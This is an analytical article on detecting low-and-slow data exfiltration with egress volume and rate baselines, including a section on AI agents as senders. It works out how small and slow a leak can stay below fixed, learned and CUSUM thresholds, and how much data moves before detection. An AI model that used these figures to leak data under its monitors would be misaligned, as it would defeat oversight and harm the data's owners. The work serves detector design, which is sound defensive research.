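# Low-and-slow data exfiltration and the limits of egress volume and rate baselines

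## What does egress telemetry record, and what is a volume or rate baseline?

Data exfiltration is the unauthorised transfer of data out of a computer or network. The sender may be an intruder, an employee with a valid login, or a program running on one of the network's own machines. In low-and-slow exfiltration, the sender moves the data in small amounts over a long time so that no single hour or day looks unusual. *Malicious Overtones* (Powell, 2019) explains that this is hard to catch because the transfer can run at a low data rate to an otherwise legitimate remote site, without producing any event that stands out from the surrounding traffic.

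Defenders who look for such transfers mostly use egress telemetry, records of the traffic leaving a network or a sandbox (an isolated computing environment with few outside connections). These records are summaries, because few organisations can afford to store a full copy of everything they send, and encryption would make most of the copy unreadable anyway. A detector can therefore use only the information in the summary, which varies a good deal between the common kinds of summary.

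### Flow records, proxy logs and DNS logs

A network breaks data into packets, each with a header that carries its addresses. A flow record summarizes the packets of one conversation. *Specification of the IP Flow Information Export (IPFIX) Protocol* (Claise, Trammell and Aitken, 2013) defines a flow as packets that pass an observation point within some time interval and share certain properties. Traditionally, these are the source and destination addresses, the source and destination ports, and the transport protocol. A port is a number that marks which service or program on a machine the traffic belongs to. The metering device reads packet headers, and the record holds totals such as the number of bytes.

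*Flow log record examples*, from the cloud provider Amazon Web Services, includes a pair of records for a cloud server calling Amazon's storage service. The outbound record lists 7 packets and 471 bytes, with start and end times 57 seconds apart. The inbound record lists 14 packets and 15,044 bytes. An analyst can calculate an average outbound rate of about 8 bytes per second, but can't tell from these records what the 471 bytes were, which program sent them, or whether they left all at once or gradually over the 57 seconds.

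That last gap can be much wider. According to AWS's *Flow log records*, each record totals a flow's traffic over a period of up to ten minutes by default, or one minute if the customer chooses, which hides any shorter peak. Some records go missing when the logging service runs out of capacity. AWS's *Flow log limitations* also lists traffic that is never recorded, including the lookups that servers send to Amazon's own DNS server. A detector that relied only on flow logs would not count any bytes leaked through those lookups.

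Even "bytes" has more than one meaning. Zeek, an open-source network monitor, keeps two counts for each connection. In the example in Zeek's *conn.log*, a machine requests a web page and sends 77 bytes of application data, but 397 bytes once the packet headers are included. For a big upload in full-sized packets the headers add only a few per cent. For very small messages they can multiply the volume by five, which helps the defender, since more bytes show up than the sender has usefully moved. A limit of so many bytes is therefore ambiguous until someone specifies which count it applies to. (The reference pages for Zeek add that the application count for TCP, the protocol that carries most web traffic, may be inaccurate on large connections.)

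A proxy log comes from a server that makes web requests on behalf of the machines behind it. Squid's *Customizable Log Formats* describes the log of one widely used proxy. Each line gives the time, the duration, the client's address, the URL, the content type and, where the proxy has it, the user's name, which is far more detail than a flow record contains. The default "bytes" column counts data delivered to the client, so a baseline built on it would measure downloads. Uploads would appear in the size of the request, an optional field that an administrator has to add to the log format.

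Encryption also removes much of the detail from the proxy log. For an ordinary HTTPS site, the client requests a tunnel through the proxy, and the proxy writes one line for the whole tunnel. Jeffries (2016) confirmed in *What do the bytes and duration fields in squid log count*, a reply on the project's mailing list, that Squid handles the contents as opaque data with a size and a duration. Squid writes the line when the transaction ends, so a tunnel that stays open from Monday to Thursday appears in the log on Thursday, as a single total.

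DNS, the Domain Name System, turns names such as zeek.org into network addresses. For each lookup, Zeek's *dns.log* records the machine that made it, the name, the type of question and the answer. The manual warns that intruders can hide data in lookups, and that DNS suits them because administrators tend to allow it everywhere. The sample entries have no byte count. The sizes are in the connection log, which is linked by a shared identifier and lists the destination as the resolver, the server that answers lookups for everyone. A per-destination volume limit on connection records would therefore count all lookups as traffic to the resolver. If a machine encrypts its lookups, they don't appear in the DNS log.

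### What encryption leaves in view

Encryption hides the contents of a message, but an observer can still see the packets' destination address, which routers need to read, and their length and timing. Packt's *Record padding*, a chapter from a textbook on TLS (Transport Layer Security, the protocol behind HTTPS), explains that an eavesdropper can learn from this who is talking to whom, how much, how often and when. TLS 1.3 lets the parties pad their messages to disguise the true size, but padding only adds bytes, so a defender can still treat the visible count as an upper limit on the data that left. Ford, in *Metadata Protection Considerations for TLS Present and Future*, judged that TLS 1.3 offered little protection against analysis of lengths and timings. A draft survey from the IRTF (Internet Research Task Force) collects attacks that use such patterns to identify social media clients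 and streamed videos inside encrypted connections.

Destinations are becoming harder to observe than sizes and times. In ordinary TLS 1.3, the client's first message contains the site's name in plain text. *TLS Encrypted Client Hello*, a standard by Rescorla, Oku and colleagues published in March 2026, specifies how to encrypt that name. An observer can still see the network address and any unencrypted DNS lookups, but many sites share one address at a large hosting provider, so the observer may learn only that a machine contacted that provider. This makes per-destination detection harder, because a leak to one obscure site is counted together with ordinary traffic to every other site at the same address.

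### Four choices behind a baseline

A baseline is the usual level and spread of a traffic measure for one entity, learned from that entity's past or from its peers. Turning it into a detector requires four choices.

The entity is what the baseline describes: a host, a user, an AI agent, a destination, or a pair such as one host and one destination. The measure is what the detector counts, such as bytes sent or connections opened. The detection window is the period over which the detector adds up traffic before checking it against the threshold, the value above which it raises an alarm. Changing any of these changes the detector. For example, a host that sends 60 MB to each of two destinations in a day exceeds a limit of 100 MB a day per host, but not a limit of 100 MB a day per host-destination pair. Logs count bytes while engineers quote link speeds in bits per second, so comparing the two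 requires converting at eight bits to the byte.

Limits differ in what they measure and over what window. A volume limit caps the bytes per window. If it is 500 MB per host per day, a host that sends 600 MB in a day exceeds it, however it spaces the traffic. A frequency limit caps the connections per window. If it is 100 connections an hour to one destination, a program that calls a server every 30 seconds exceeds it with 120, even if each call carries 200 bytes and the hour's total is only 24 kB. A burst limit caps the peak within a short span, such as 50 MB per host in any one minute. A host that sends 60 MB in one minute and nothing else all day exceeds that limit while using 12% of its daily volume allowance. The 600 MB host, if it sends evenly around the clock, averages about 0.4 MB a minute and stays far below the burst limit. A burst limit also requires telemetry with short enough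 intervals, because ten-minute flow records cannot show a one-minute peak.

### A fixed limit and a learned one

The simplest threshold is the same for every entity. Splunk, whose software many organisations use to search their logs, publishes ready-made rules of this kind. Its *High Volume of Bytes Out to Url* rule adds up the bytes that each source sends to each URL in two-minute blocks and flags any total above 1.07 billion bytes, roughly one gigabyte. The entity is therefore a source-URL pair, and the rule sets no limit on a source's total across all URLs.

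To reach the threshold, a source has to average about 8.9 MB per second, or 71 megabits per second, for the full two minutes. A day has 720 such blocks, so traffic to one URL could total nearly 770 GB in a day without any block crossing the threshold. The rule is meant only to catch a bulk upload in progress. Splunk notes that any legitimate large upload may also trigger it, ships it switched off, and asks users to adjust the threshold to their own environment.

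Such thresholds can differ widely. Another Splunk search for large web uploads picks out log entries with more than 300,000 bytes sent and outbound bytes that are more than half the inbound. That threshold is about 3,600 times lower than the one in the two-minute rule, though the two are not strictly comparable because this search tests single log entries and the two-minute rule tests a sum.

Powell argues that static rules are generally too inflexible to recognise normal traffic that resembles theft, such as a remote backup or an upload to Google Drive. The alternative is to learn the limit from the entity's own past; thirty days is a common learning period in commercial products. In its simplest form the detector takes the average μ of the past windows and their standard deviation σ, a measure of how widely they scatter, and alarms when a new window exceeds

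μ + kσ

where k is a number that the operator picks. Take a workstation that sends 200 MB on an average day with a standard deviation of 40 MB. With k = 3 its threshold is 320 MB. A quiet server that averages 5 MB with a standard deviation of 1 MB gets a threshold of 8 MB. A fixed limit of 320 MB for both would let the server send sixty times its usual volume unremarked.

Powell built a more elaborate detector on the same principle. It uses only the number of bytes in and out over time, not their contents, so it works on encrypted traffic. After training on days or weeks of one host's traffic, it labels the host's whole exchange with each remote system as normal or as exfiltration. It wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of normal exchanges. It did well on a workstation but had trouble with web servers, which normally send a lot of data out.

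A baseline learned from past traffic includes any leak that was already running during the learning period, a weakness that a fixed threshold does not have.

### False alarms and missed detections

A detector can fail by alarming on harmless traffic or by missing a leak, and moving the threshold reduces one kind of failure but increases the other. Suppose daily volumes for the workstation above follow a bell curve, although real traffic is less regular. With k = 3, about 0.135% of harmless days would cross the threshold, so an organisation with 1,000 such workstations would get between one and two false alarms a day on average. If one of the machines leaked 100 MB a day on top of its usual 200 MB, the detector would have about a 31% chance of catching it on any given day.

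Lowering k to 2 reduces the threshold to 280 MB. The chance of catching the leak on a given day rises to about 69%, but false alarms rise to about 23 a day, and somebody has to investigate each one. A claim that a detector can catch a leak of a certain size therefore means little without its false alarm rate. That rate needs a unit, such as per host per day, per connection, or, as with Powell's 2%, per exchange with a remote system.

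### When the sender is an AI agent

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that works through a task in steps. At each step, the model's output selects an action, such as running a command or fetching a web page. Ordinary software carries out the action and returns the result to the model as input for the next step. Many tasks need the network, so the operator permits certain connections, perhaps to a code repository, a search service or a library of software packages. Permission to use these connections does not necessarily authorise every transfer the agent makes over them. Egress telemetry records the agent as a host, an account or a sandbox address, and a baseline for it requires the same four choices as any other baseline.

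For both human and machine senders, the limits of volume and rate baselines can be assessed with three quantitative questions. How small a steady leak can a detector catch at a tolerable false alarm rate? How long a detection window does it need to catch a smaller one, and what are the drawbacks of a longer window? How many days would a leak below the detection limit take to move a payload (the data to be leaked, measured after compression) that is worth stealing?

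## How small a steady leak can a volume or rate limit detect?

A per-window limit caps what an entity can send in one window, so the total it can send grows in proportion to the number of windows. Under the volume limit of 500 MB per host per day, a host whose ordinary traffic is 200 MB a day can leak another 300 MB a day without exceeding the limit. That adds up to 9 GB in 30 days and about 110 GB in a year.

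A frequency limit doesn't bound volume unless something also caps the amount of data per connection. Under a limit of 100 connections an hour to one destination, a host can make 2,400 a day. Those connections would move 480 kB in total at 200 bytes each, or 2.4 GB at 1 MB each.

A burst limit of 50 MB per host in any one minute permits 72 GB a day, 144 times the daily volume limit, so it can slow bulk theft but has no effect on a steady leak.

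Dividing a byte limit by the length of its window gives the long-run rate it permits. A limit of 50 MB a minute permits about 830 kilobytes per second (6.7 megabits per second), and a limit of 500 MB a day permits about 5.8 kilobytes per second (46 kilobits per second). If several limits apply to the same host, the one with the lowest long-run rate constrains a steady leak.

The bounds also add up across entities. A limit of 100 MB a day per host-destination pair lets a host with 40 destinations send 4 GB a day. A limit of 500 MB a day per host lets a network of 1,000 hosts send 500 GB a day. The figures in the rest of this section are per host unless stated otherwise.

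A learned threshold of μ + kσ is kσ above the average. For the workstation that averages 200 MB a day with a standard deviation of 40 MB, k = 3 leaves room for 120 MB a day above the average, or 3.6 GB a month. But a leak of 120 MB a day would cross the threshold whenever ordinary traffic was above average, which is about half of all days.

### The lowest detectable rate

Suppose a host's daily totals are independent of one another, with average μ and standard deviation σ. The detector adds up W days and compares the sum with a threshold. The sum has an average of Wμ. Its standard deviation is σ√W and not Wσ, because high days and low days partly cancel (for independent quantities the variances add, which gives Wσ², and the standard deviation is the square root of that). A detector that alarms at k standard deviations therefore has its threshold at

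Wμ + kσ√W

A steady leak of r per day adds rW to the sum. The average sum reaches the threshold when rW = kσ√W, so the lowest detectable rate is

r = kσ/√W

and the total lost over the window at that rate is kσ√W. A longer window lowers the rate that the detector can catch but raises the amount that has left by the time it does.

The table shows this calculation for k = 4 and two hosts, a noisy one with σ = 100 MB and a quiet one with σ = 1 MB.

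| Window | Lowest detectable rate, σ = 100 MB | Lost in the window | Lowest detectable rate, σ = 1 MB | Lost in the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 400 MB a day | 400 MB | 4 MB a day | 4 MB |
| 7 days | 151 MB a day | 1.1 GB | 1.5 MB a day | 11 MB |
| 30 days | 73 MB a day | 2.2 GB | 0.73 MB a day | 22 MB |
| 90 days | 42 MB a day | 3.8 GB | 0.42 MB a day | 38 MB |
| 365 days | 21 MB a day | 7.6 GB | 0.21 MB a day | 76 MB |

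For comparison with link speeds, 73 MB a day is about 845 bytes per second, or 6.8 kilobits per second.

"Detectable" here means an even chance of being caught in one window. When a leak runs at exactly r, the average sum equals the threshold, and random variation puts the actual sum below it half the time. Radio astronomers have the same problem with faint signals. *Eighteen new fast radio bursts in the High Time Resolution Universe survey* (2024) notes that a strict threshold at 10 standard deviations could miss 50% of the events whose real strength is 10, and 16% of those at 11. Similarly, for a detector with k = 4 and a 30-day window, a leak must run at five standard deviations instead of four to have an 84% chance of being caught in one window. For the noisy host, that is 91 MB a day instead of 73. A chance of about 98% takes six standard deviations, or 110 MB a day, which adds up to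 3.3 GB over the 30 days.

Leaks below the lowest detectable rate can do more damage than the table suggests. Suppose the noisy host leaks half of 73 MB a day and the detector checks consecutive, non-overlapping 30-day windows. The leak now shifts each sum by two standard deviations, so the detector raises an alarm only when random variation adds another two, which happens in about 2.3% of windows. On average the alarm takes 44 windows, or about 3.6 years, and 48 GB has left by then. Detection takes this long because the detector starts a new sum with each window and doesn't carry over the modest excess from the previous one.

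If the sums follow a bell curve, k = 4 gives one false alarm in about 31,600 clean windows. With 1,000 hosts and daily windows, that is one every 32 days. The radio astronomers' rule is to set the threshold so that the number of trials times the chance of a false alarm is less than one. For 1,000 hosts checked daily for a year, this requires a k of about 4.55, which raises the noisy host's lowest detectable rate for a single day from 400 to 455 MB.

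The table does not account for the lower k that longer windows allow. A detector that checks one 30-day sum per month makes a thirtieth as many checks as a daily detector, so at k = 4 the 1,000 hosts would produce one false alarm in about 2.6 years. An operator who accepts one every 32 days could lower k to about 3.1, which would reduce the lowest detectable rate from 73 to 57 MB a day. If the detector recalculates the 30-day sum every day, it makes more checks and k has to be somewhat higher. All these figures assume that traffic follows a bell curve. Real traffic has more extreme days, so real detection limits are higher.

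### A quieter baseline or a longer window

The lowest detectable rate is proportional to σ and inversely proportional to the square root of W, so halving it by lengthening the window requires a window four times as long. Lowering the noisy host's limit from 400 MB a day to 4 MB a day, the quiet host's limit with one day of data, would require a window of 10,000 days, or about 27 years. A leak of 4 MB a day would total 40 GB by the end of that window, compared with 4 MB on the quiet host. Time spent reducing noise in a baseline therefore usually improves detection more than the same time spent extending the log archive.

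The size of the smallest detectable leak depends on the scatter of the traffic, not its volume. A server that uploads a 10 GB backup every night, give or take 1 MB, has σ = 1 MB once the detector accounts for the backup. If the backup runs on irregular nights and the detector treats it as random, σ is several gigabytes, and a leak of 100 MB a day goes undetected for years. A detector can therefore find smaller leaks by predicting and subtracting regular patterns, such as scheduled jobs, software updates and the difference between weekdays and weekends.

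*Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information* (Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar problem in radio, where a hidden signal lies on top of a public one. The observer subtracts as much of the public signal as possible, which leaves receiver noise plus an error from imperfect subtraction. The amount of data that can stay hidden is proportional to the variance of this remainder, so a strong public signal gives no cover if the observer can subtract it cleanly. The formula is for a radio channel with Gaussian noise and doesn't carry over to network logs, where the lowest detectable rate is proportional to the remainder's standard deviation, not its variance. In both cases, though, less data can stay hidden when the remainder is smaller.

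Splitting a host's traffic by destination is another way to get less noisy baselines, but these can miss a leak spread across many destinations. Suppose a host's σ of 100 MB a day comes from 25 destinations that vary independently and equally. Each host-destination pair then has a σ of 20 MB a day, so with k = 4 and a one-day window, a leak to one destination becomes detectable at 80 MB a day instead of 400. A leak spread equally across all 25 reaches the pair thresholds only at 2,000 MB a day in total, while the host baseline detects it at 400. Neither baseline replaces the other, and running both increases the number of checks, and with it the k needed to keep false alarms at the same level.

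### CUSUM, step by step

The operator has to choose a window's length without knowing how slow the leak will be. The cumulative sum test (CUSUM) avoids this choice. E. S. Page, a statistician at the University of Cambridge, published it in 1954 for industrial quality control, to detect small, lasting changes in a product's measurements. For egress traffic it works as follows.

The operator chooses the size of leak to look for, δ per day. The detector keeps one running total per host, which starts at zero. Each day it adds that day's traffic minus the average μ, and then subtracts an allowance of δ/2. If the result is negative, the detector sets the total back to zero. If the total passes a limit H, it alarms:

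Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − μ − δ/2), with an alarm when Sₜ > H

On a host with μ = 200 MB and δ = 20 MB, the detector subtracts 210 MB from each day's traffic and adds the result to a running total. Starting from zero, a day of 270 MB brings the total to 60 MB. A day of 120 MB would then bring it to −30 MB, so the detector resets it to zero. Days of 245 and 310 MB then raise it to 35 and 135 MB. Without a leak, the total loses 10 MB a day on average and keeps falling back to zero. With a leak of 20 MB a day, it gains 10 MB a day on average and eventually reaches H.

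The allowance of δ/2 is the default in the statistics program JMP, and it has a reason. Maghsoodloo (2013), in *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts*, a set of university lecture notes, derives it from the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observed values if the average has risen by δ, divided by their probability if it has not. For values on a bell curve, the logarithm of this ratio changes each day by

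(δ/σ²)(x − μ − δ/2)

Apart from the factor δ/σ², this is what the detector adds to its running total. The total measures, in megabytes, the evidence for a leak.

An example from the same notes shows why the reset to zero matters. It uses 35 hourly measurements of a process with a target of 12 and a variance of 1.8, and the aim is to detect a rise to 13. The test in the example has no reset. It adds up all deviations from 12 since the start and raises an alarm if the sum after t hours exceeds 8.10 + 0.5t. The measurements run slightly low for about a day, then the last five jump to an average of 14.4. The test raises no alarm because the earlier deficit offsets most of the jump, leaving a final sum of 3.9 against a limit of 25.6. With the reset, the total for the same data is zero when the jump begins and reaches 9.5 at the last measurement, above the limit of 8.10. A host that sits idle over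 a holiday would build up the same kind of deficit, and without the reset, a leak that began afterwards would have to offset it before the test could raise an alarm.

### How long CUSUM takes

The usual yardstick for false alarms in this field is γ, the mean time between them. The standard result for the delay, due to the statistician Gary Lorden, divides the natural logarithm of γ by the average evidence that one day of leaking provides. The measure of evidence is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, D, which says how easily one can tell two probability distributions apart. When a leak shifts a bell curve by δ without changing its width, D = δ²/(2σ²). The approximate delay is therefore

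2σ² ln γ / δ²

For σ = 100 MB, δ = 20 MB a day and γ = 10,000 days, D is 0.02 and ln γ is 9.2. The detection delay, ln γ / D, is about 460 days, in which the host loses about 9 GB. With 1,000 hosts, a γ of 10,000 days per host still means a false alarm every ten days.

Because of the square in the formula, a leak at half the rate takes four times as long to detect, so the total lost doubles. The formula also confirms that a leak is detected sooner against a quiet baseline. With σ = 10 MB and everything else unchanged, it gives a detection time of about five days. The approximation isn't accurate over so short a period, but it is right that detection would be faster.

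At small shifts, however, Lorden's formula is too pessimistic. It goes with an alarm limit of h = ln γ on the scale of the log-likelihood ratio. *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015) points out that the mean time to a false alarm is at least e^h for any limit h, so ln γ is always high enough. It can be much higher than necessary. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, prove that as the shift becomes small, two older approximations become exact:

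mean time between false alarms = (e^h − h − 1)/D

mean delay = (e^(−h) + h − 1)/D

With h = 9.2 and D = 0.02, the first of these gives about 500,000 days between false alarms, fifty times longer than the operator asked for. Lowering h to about 5.3 brings this back to 10,000 days and reduces the limit H from 4.6 GB to 2.7 GB. The delay is then about 217 days and the loss about 4.3 GB, less than half of the first estimate. Setting a CUSUM limit with the simple rule therefore halves its detection speed for leaks of this size.

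Under the assumptions made so far, no other test would do better than CUSUM with the same daily totals. George Moustakides proved that among all rules with a given mean time between false alarms, CUSUM has the shortest average delay in the worst case, taken over when the leak starts and what the traffic was just before. The proof assumes that the days are independent and that the detector has the right distributions for clean traffic and for traffic with the leak.

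In practice, nobody knows δ in advance. If the operator has tuned the detector to 20 MB a day and the real leak is 8 MB, the daily allowance of 10 MB exceeds the leak. The running total then falls by 2 MB a day on average, and an alarm depends on a chance run of busy days. Choosing δ therefore means deciding which leaks to ignore, and leaks below half of δ mostly go undetected. An operator can run several totals side by side with different values of δ, but this causes more false alarms or requires higher limits.

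Ramtin and colleagues also consider a sender who knows γ and uses it to choose the size of the shift. They call the sender covert if the detection delay is of the same order as γ, so the alarm comes hardly sooner than a false one would. For normally distributed traffic, this happens when the shift is around σ/√γ, which is 1 MB a day in the example. Even a detector tuned to exactly that rate would take about 5,600 days to raise an alarm, compared with 10,000 days between false alarms, so an analyst would have little reason to believe it.

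In the same analysis, the most that a steady leak can move before detection grows only as σ√γ, up to a constant. For the noisy host, a leak of 5 MB a day takes about four years to detect and moves 7.4 GB in that time, while the leak of 1 MB a day moves 5.6 GB before detection. If the detector is tuned to the leak's rate, the average loss stays below about 8 GB at any rate. Making false alarms four times rarer doubles this limit. A fixed window has no usefully low limit, as the 48 GB above shows.

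Both results require the baseline to stay correct for years on end. Few networks look the same after four years, let alone fifteen.

### The square-root limit on hidden packets

CUSUM has to allow for a leak that may start at any time. Soltani, Goeckel and colleagues (2019) address a simpler problem in *Fundamental Limits of Covert Packet Insertion*. They work out how much a sender can hide among packets on a network link from someone who watches a single interval of known length and then decides whether there is a leak.

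In their model, an authorised sender transmits packets as a Poisson process with rate λ, so packets arrive independently and at random, at an average of λ per second. A second sender inserts extra packets into the stream. An observer sees when packets pass but can't tell who sent them, and must decide after time T whether anyone has inserted packets. If the observer ignores the traffic and guesses, the probabilities of a false alarm and of a missed detection add up to 1. In the theorem, the extra packets count as hidden if no test can bring this sum below 1 − ε, for some small ε.

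Under the theorem, the sender can hide on the order of √(λT) packets. In the proof, the number is ε√(2λT). If a link carries one packet per second on average, and ε is 0.1, so that the best possible test is at most slightly better than guessing, the sender can hide about 42 packets in a day, 230 in 30 days and 790 in a year. At 1,500 bytes each, the usual maximum, that is about 62 kB, 340 kB and 1.2 MB. The total grows with time, but the average rate falls toward zero, from 42 packets a day over a single day to about 2 a day over a year.

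Conversely, the observer will eventually detect a sender whose inserted total grows faster than √(λT). The number of ordinary packets in time T averages λT with a standard deviation of √(λT). If the observer raises an alarm when the count exceeds λT by more than √(λT/α), the chance of a false alarm stays below α. With α = 1%, the threshold for the example link is 2,940 packets above the daily average of 86,400. An inserted total that grows faster than √(λT) eventually exceeds any multiple of the standard deviation, so the chance of missing it goes to zero as T grows. This holds for every way of inserting packets, because the test uses only the count.

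The threshold is again kσ√W, with √(λT) for the scatter of the sum and k = 10. The proof uses Chebyshev's inequality, which is conservative because it holds for any distribution. For a Poisson count this large, k = 2.3 would give the same 1%. The theorem also shows that, within this model, no detector can beat simple counting by more than a constant factor, so a more sophisticated one would still have the same square-root scaling.

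The result comes from work on radio. Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012), in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, proved that a transmitter can hide on the order of √n bits in n uses of a noisy channel. *Hiding Information in Noise* (2015) explains the result intuitively. The total noise power over n observations stays within a multiple of √n of its average, so a hidden signal has to fit within that margin. *From Classical to Quantum Channels* (2026) lists later extensions to quantum channels.

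Real packets don't follow a Poisson process very well, as Soltani and colleagues acknowledge. Their second theorem covers other distributions of the gaps between packets and gives the same limit of about √N hidden packets in a stream of N. It still requires the gaps to be independent, and it excludes some distributions, including the Pareto distribution, a common model for quantities with occasional very large values. Real traffic is also correlated from one hour or day to the next, which reduces the benefit of watching for longer.

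### When the observer does not know the baseline exactly

The theorem's result depends heavily on its assumption that the observer knows λ exactly. Suppose the observer of the example link knows the rate only to within 1%. Over a day, that uncertainty amounts to 864 packets either way, about three times the random scatter of 294. Over 30 days, it amounts to about 26,000 packets, against a scatter of 1,600. The uncertainty grows in proportion to time, while the scatter grows with the square root of time, so the uncertainty exceeds the scatter after 10,000 packets, which takes less than three hours on this link. From then on, about 1% of the traffic could be hidden packets, however long the observer watches.

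A learned baseline always has some error of this sort. If the detector estimates μ from m clean days, the estimate has a standard deviation of σ/√m. The uncertainty in the expected sum over W days is then W times that, and it comes on top of the scatter of the sum itself. The lowest detectable rate becomes

kσ√(1/W + 1/m)

With thirty days of learning, a 30-day window, k = 4 and σ = 100 MB, this gives 103 MB a day rather than 73. Even an infinitely long window can't get below kσ/√m, which is 73 MB a day, so extending the detection window from a month to a year doesn't help much if the learning period stays at 30 days. Learning from a full year of clean history lowers that floor to 21 MB a day.

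Many detectors continuously relearn the baseline from the most recent days, which makes a steady leak even harder to detect. The leak enters the average, and once it has run for the whole learning period, it no longer shows up as an excess. The CUSUM in the example needs 217 days to detect 20 MB a day, so a baseline that renews itself every 30 days would absorb the leak long before the alarm. The operator has to hold the baseline fixed, or at least compare it with an older one, for longer than the intended detection delay.

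Researchers on hidden radio signals have disagreed about whether the square-root limit still holds when the observer doesn't know the baseline. The introduction to *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (Sobers, Bash and colleagues, 2016) summarizes the dispute. Early results showed that a transmitter can keep up a constant hidden rate if the observer is unsure of the noise level. A later paper showed that the square-root limit returns if the noise level is constant and the observer can listen for long enough, because the observer can measure the noise during quiet periods, even without knowing when a transmission might begin. In the formula above, this is the case in which m keeps growing along with W.

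The conclusion changes if the background level varies. Sobers and colleagues add a jammer that doesn't coordinate with the hidden transmitter and transmits noise at a power that changes randomly from one time slot to the next. The transmitter can then send hidden data at a constant rate, even if the observer knows all the statistics of the arrangement and uses the best possible test. Past measurements don't help the observer because they don't reveal the noise level in the current slot. Soltani and colleagues expect that a sender on a network whose ordinary packet rate varies could similarly hide a number of packets proportional to N instead of √N, but they leave the proof to future work.

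Suppose a host averages 200 MB of outbound traffic a day in some months and 220 MB in others, depending on what its user is working on. If it leaks 20 MB a day in a 200 MB month, its daily totals have the same distribution as a clean host's in a 220 MB month, so no amount of counting within that month can separate the two.

Radio engineers call this barrier the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) wall. Tandra and Sahai (2008) showed in *SNR Walls for Signal Detection* that small modelling uncertainties, which no practical system can avoid, set a minimum signal strength below which a detector fails no matter how long it observes. *SNR Wall for Cooperative Spectrum Sensing Using Generalized Energy Detector* (2017) derives such a wall even for receivers that pool their measurements.

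The wall is easy to estimate for egress traffic. If the operator knows only that a host's clean average is within 5% of 200 MB a day, the threshold has to allow 210 MB, or it will keep raising alarms on clean hosts at the top of that range. A host that really averages 200 MB can then leak just under 10 MB a day indefinitely, or about 3.65 GB a year. CUSUM limits the total leak when the baseline is known, but here the total grows steadily without limit. A host whose true average is 190 MB can leak twice as much.

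He, Yan and Zhou (2016), in *On Covert Communication with Noise Uncertainty*, object that results of this type assume the noise level that is worst for the observer. A sender can't rely on that, so the results don't guarantee any particular degree of safety from detection. This is a fair objection, and it applies to the example too. A host that happens to average 210 MB has no room for a leak, so an extra 10 MB a day would eventually cross the threshold. But this helps a defender with 1,000 hosts only a little, since some of them will always be at the lower end of their range.

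## What does a longer detection window gain, and what does it cost to store?

If daily totals are independent, the lowest detectable rate, kσ/√W, falls as the window gets longer, but alarms come later and brief events become harder to detect. Take a noisy host with σ = 100 MB a day and a detector with k = 4. A one-day window alarms at 400 MB above the average, and a 30-day window alarms when the 30-day sum is about 2,190 MB above its average. A leak of 100 MB a day adds only one standard deviation to each day's total, but it reaches the 30-day threshold in about 22 days. A single upload of 1,000 MB is two and a half times the one-day threshold but less than half the 30-day threshold.

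Detectors that work in minutes face the same trade-off. *Assessing the Impact of a Supervised Classification Filter* (2023) describes one that adds up flow records in three-minute windows, which delays detection by three minutes. A shorter window would give the detector less statistical information, and the flow records already arrive between several seconds and a few minutes late. For DNS leaks, *Information-Based Heavy Hitters for Real-Time DNS Data Exfiltration Detection and Prevention* (2023) found that longer windows produce fewer alerts but can miss short bursts, and *Detection of Malicious and Low Throughput Data Exfiltration Over the DNS Protocol* (2017) recommends longer windows for leaks spread over several hours.

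Flow records also put a lower limit on the window. On CESNET3, the Czech academic network, the monitoring equipment splits long connections into records of up to five minutes each. Koumar, Hynek and colleagues (2026) used windows of at least ten minutes in *CESNET-TimeSeries26* because this splitting would create false spikes and gaps in shorter ones.

### Several windows at once

An operator can run several windows side by side, each with its own threshold. Sekar, Xie and colleagues tested this on worms, programs that spread by contacting other machines, in *A Multi-Resolution Approach for Worm Detection and Containment* (2006). They counted the distinct destinations each host contacted within a window. In a week of traffic from 1,133 hosts in a university department, this count grew more slowly than the window's length, because a host that contacts many new destinations in ten seconds rarely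 keeps up that rate for minutes.

To catch a worm that contacts r new destinations per second, a window of w seconds needs a threshold of r × w. The slowest worm in the study contacted one new destination every ten seconds, so a 20-second window would need a threshold of only two destinations, which harmless hosts often exceed. With a 500-second window, the threshold can be 50. But if the detector used only the 500-second window, a fast worm would reach far more machines before the alarm.

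The researchers therefore assigned each worm speed to the window with the lowest total score. The score was the number of destinations the worm would reach before detection, plus the false alarm rate multiplied by a weight that the operator chooses. They then tried the thresholds on two further days. A 20-second window on its own, set to catch the same range of worms, averaged more than 3 alarms every ten seconds. A 200-second window averaged about 0.16, and the combination of windows averaged 0.04.

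That is still about 350 alarms a day for 1,133 hosts, compared with the roughly 29,000 that the 20-second window would have raised. Fewer than 2% of the hosts caused more than 65% of the combination's alarms. Some may have been real scans, but the researchers couldn't check because their data was anonymised.

Part of the improvement from a longer window applies only to detectors that count distinct destinations. Hosts keep returning to the same destinations, so that count levels off as the window grows, while the byte total keeps rising. A longer window helps a byte-counting detector only because busy and quiet periods partly cancel out.

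Running more windows also raises the risk of false alarms. Suppose an operator runs windows of 1, 7, 30 and 90 days and wants no more false alarms than a single window would cause at k = 4. If the windows never raised false alarms together, each could cause a quarter of that number, and k would have to rise to about 4.3. In practice the windows share data and often alarm together, so a smaller increase is enough. The table shows what each of the four windows contributes to detection for the noisy host at k = 4.3, assuming the detector updates every sum daily and the days are independent.

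| Leak | Window that catches it first | Day of the alarm, on average traffic | Lost by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 MB a day | 1 day | 1 | 0.5 GB |
| 200 MB a day | 7 days | 6 | 1.2 GB |
| 100 MB a day | 30 days | 24 | 2.4 GB |
| 50 MB a day | 90 days | 82 | 4.1 GB |

### Why real traffic gains less

In real traffic, busy days tend to follow busy days because projects and large transfers continue across days. Highs and lows then cancel less, so the total over a long window varies more than the square-root rule predicts. Traffic has long-range dependence when this correlation fades so slowly that even distant periods remain noticeably related. The usual measure of the strength of this dependence is the Hurst parameter, H, which is 0.5 for independent days and approaches 1 as the dependence grows.

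Demirci, Mantelet and colleagues (2026), in *Is Forecasting Accuracy Enough?*, use a standard model in which the variance of the total traffic over a period W grows as W^(2H). If a detector adds up W days, the standard deviation of the sum is then σW^H, not σ√W. A steady leak adds rW to the sum and reaches the threshold when rW = kσW^H, so the lowest detectable rate is

r = kσW^(H−1)

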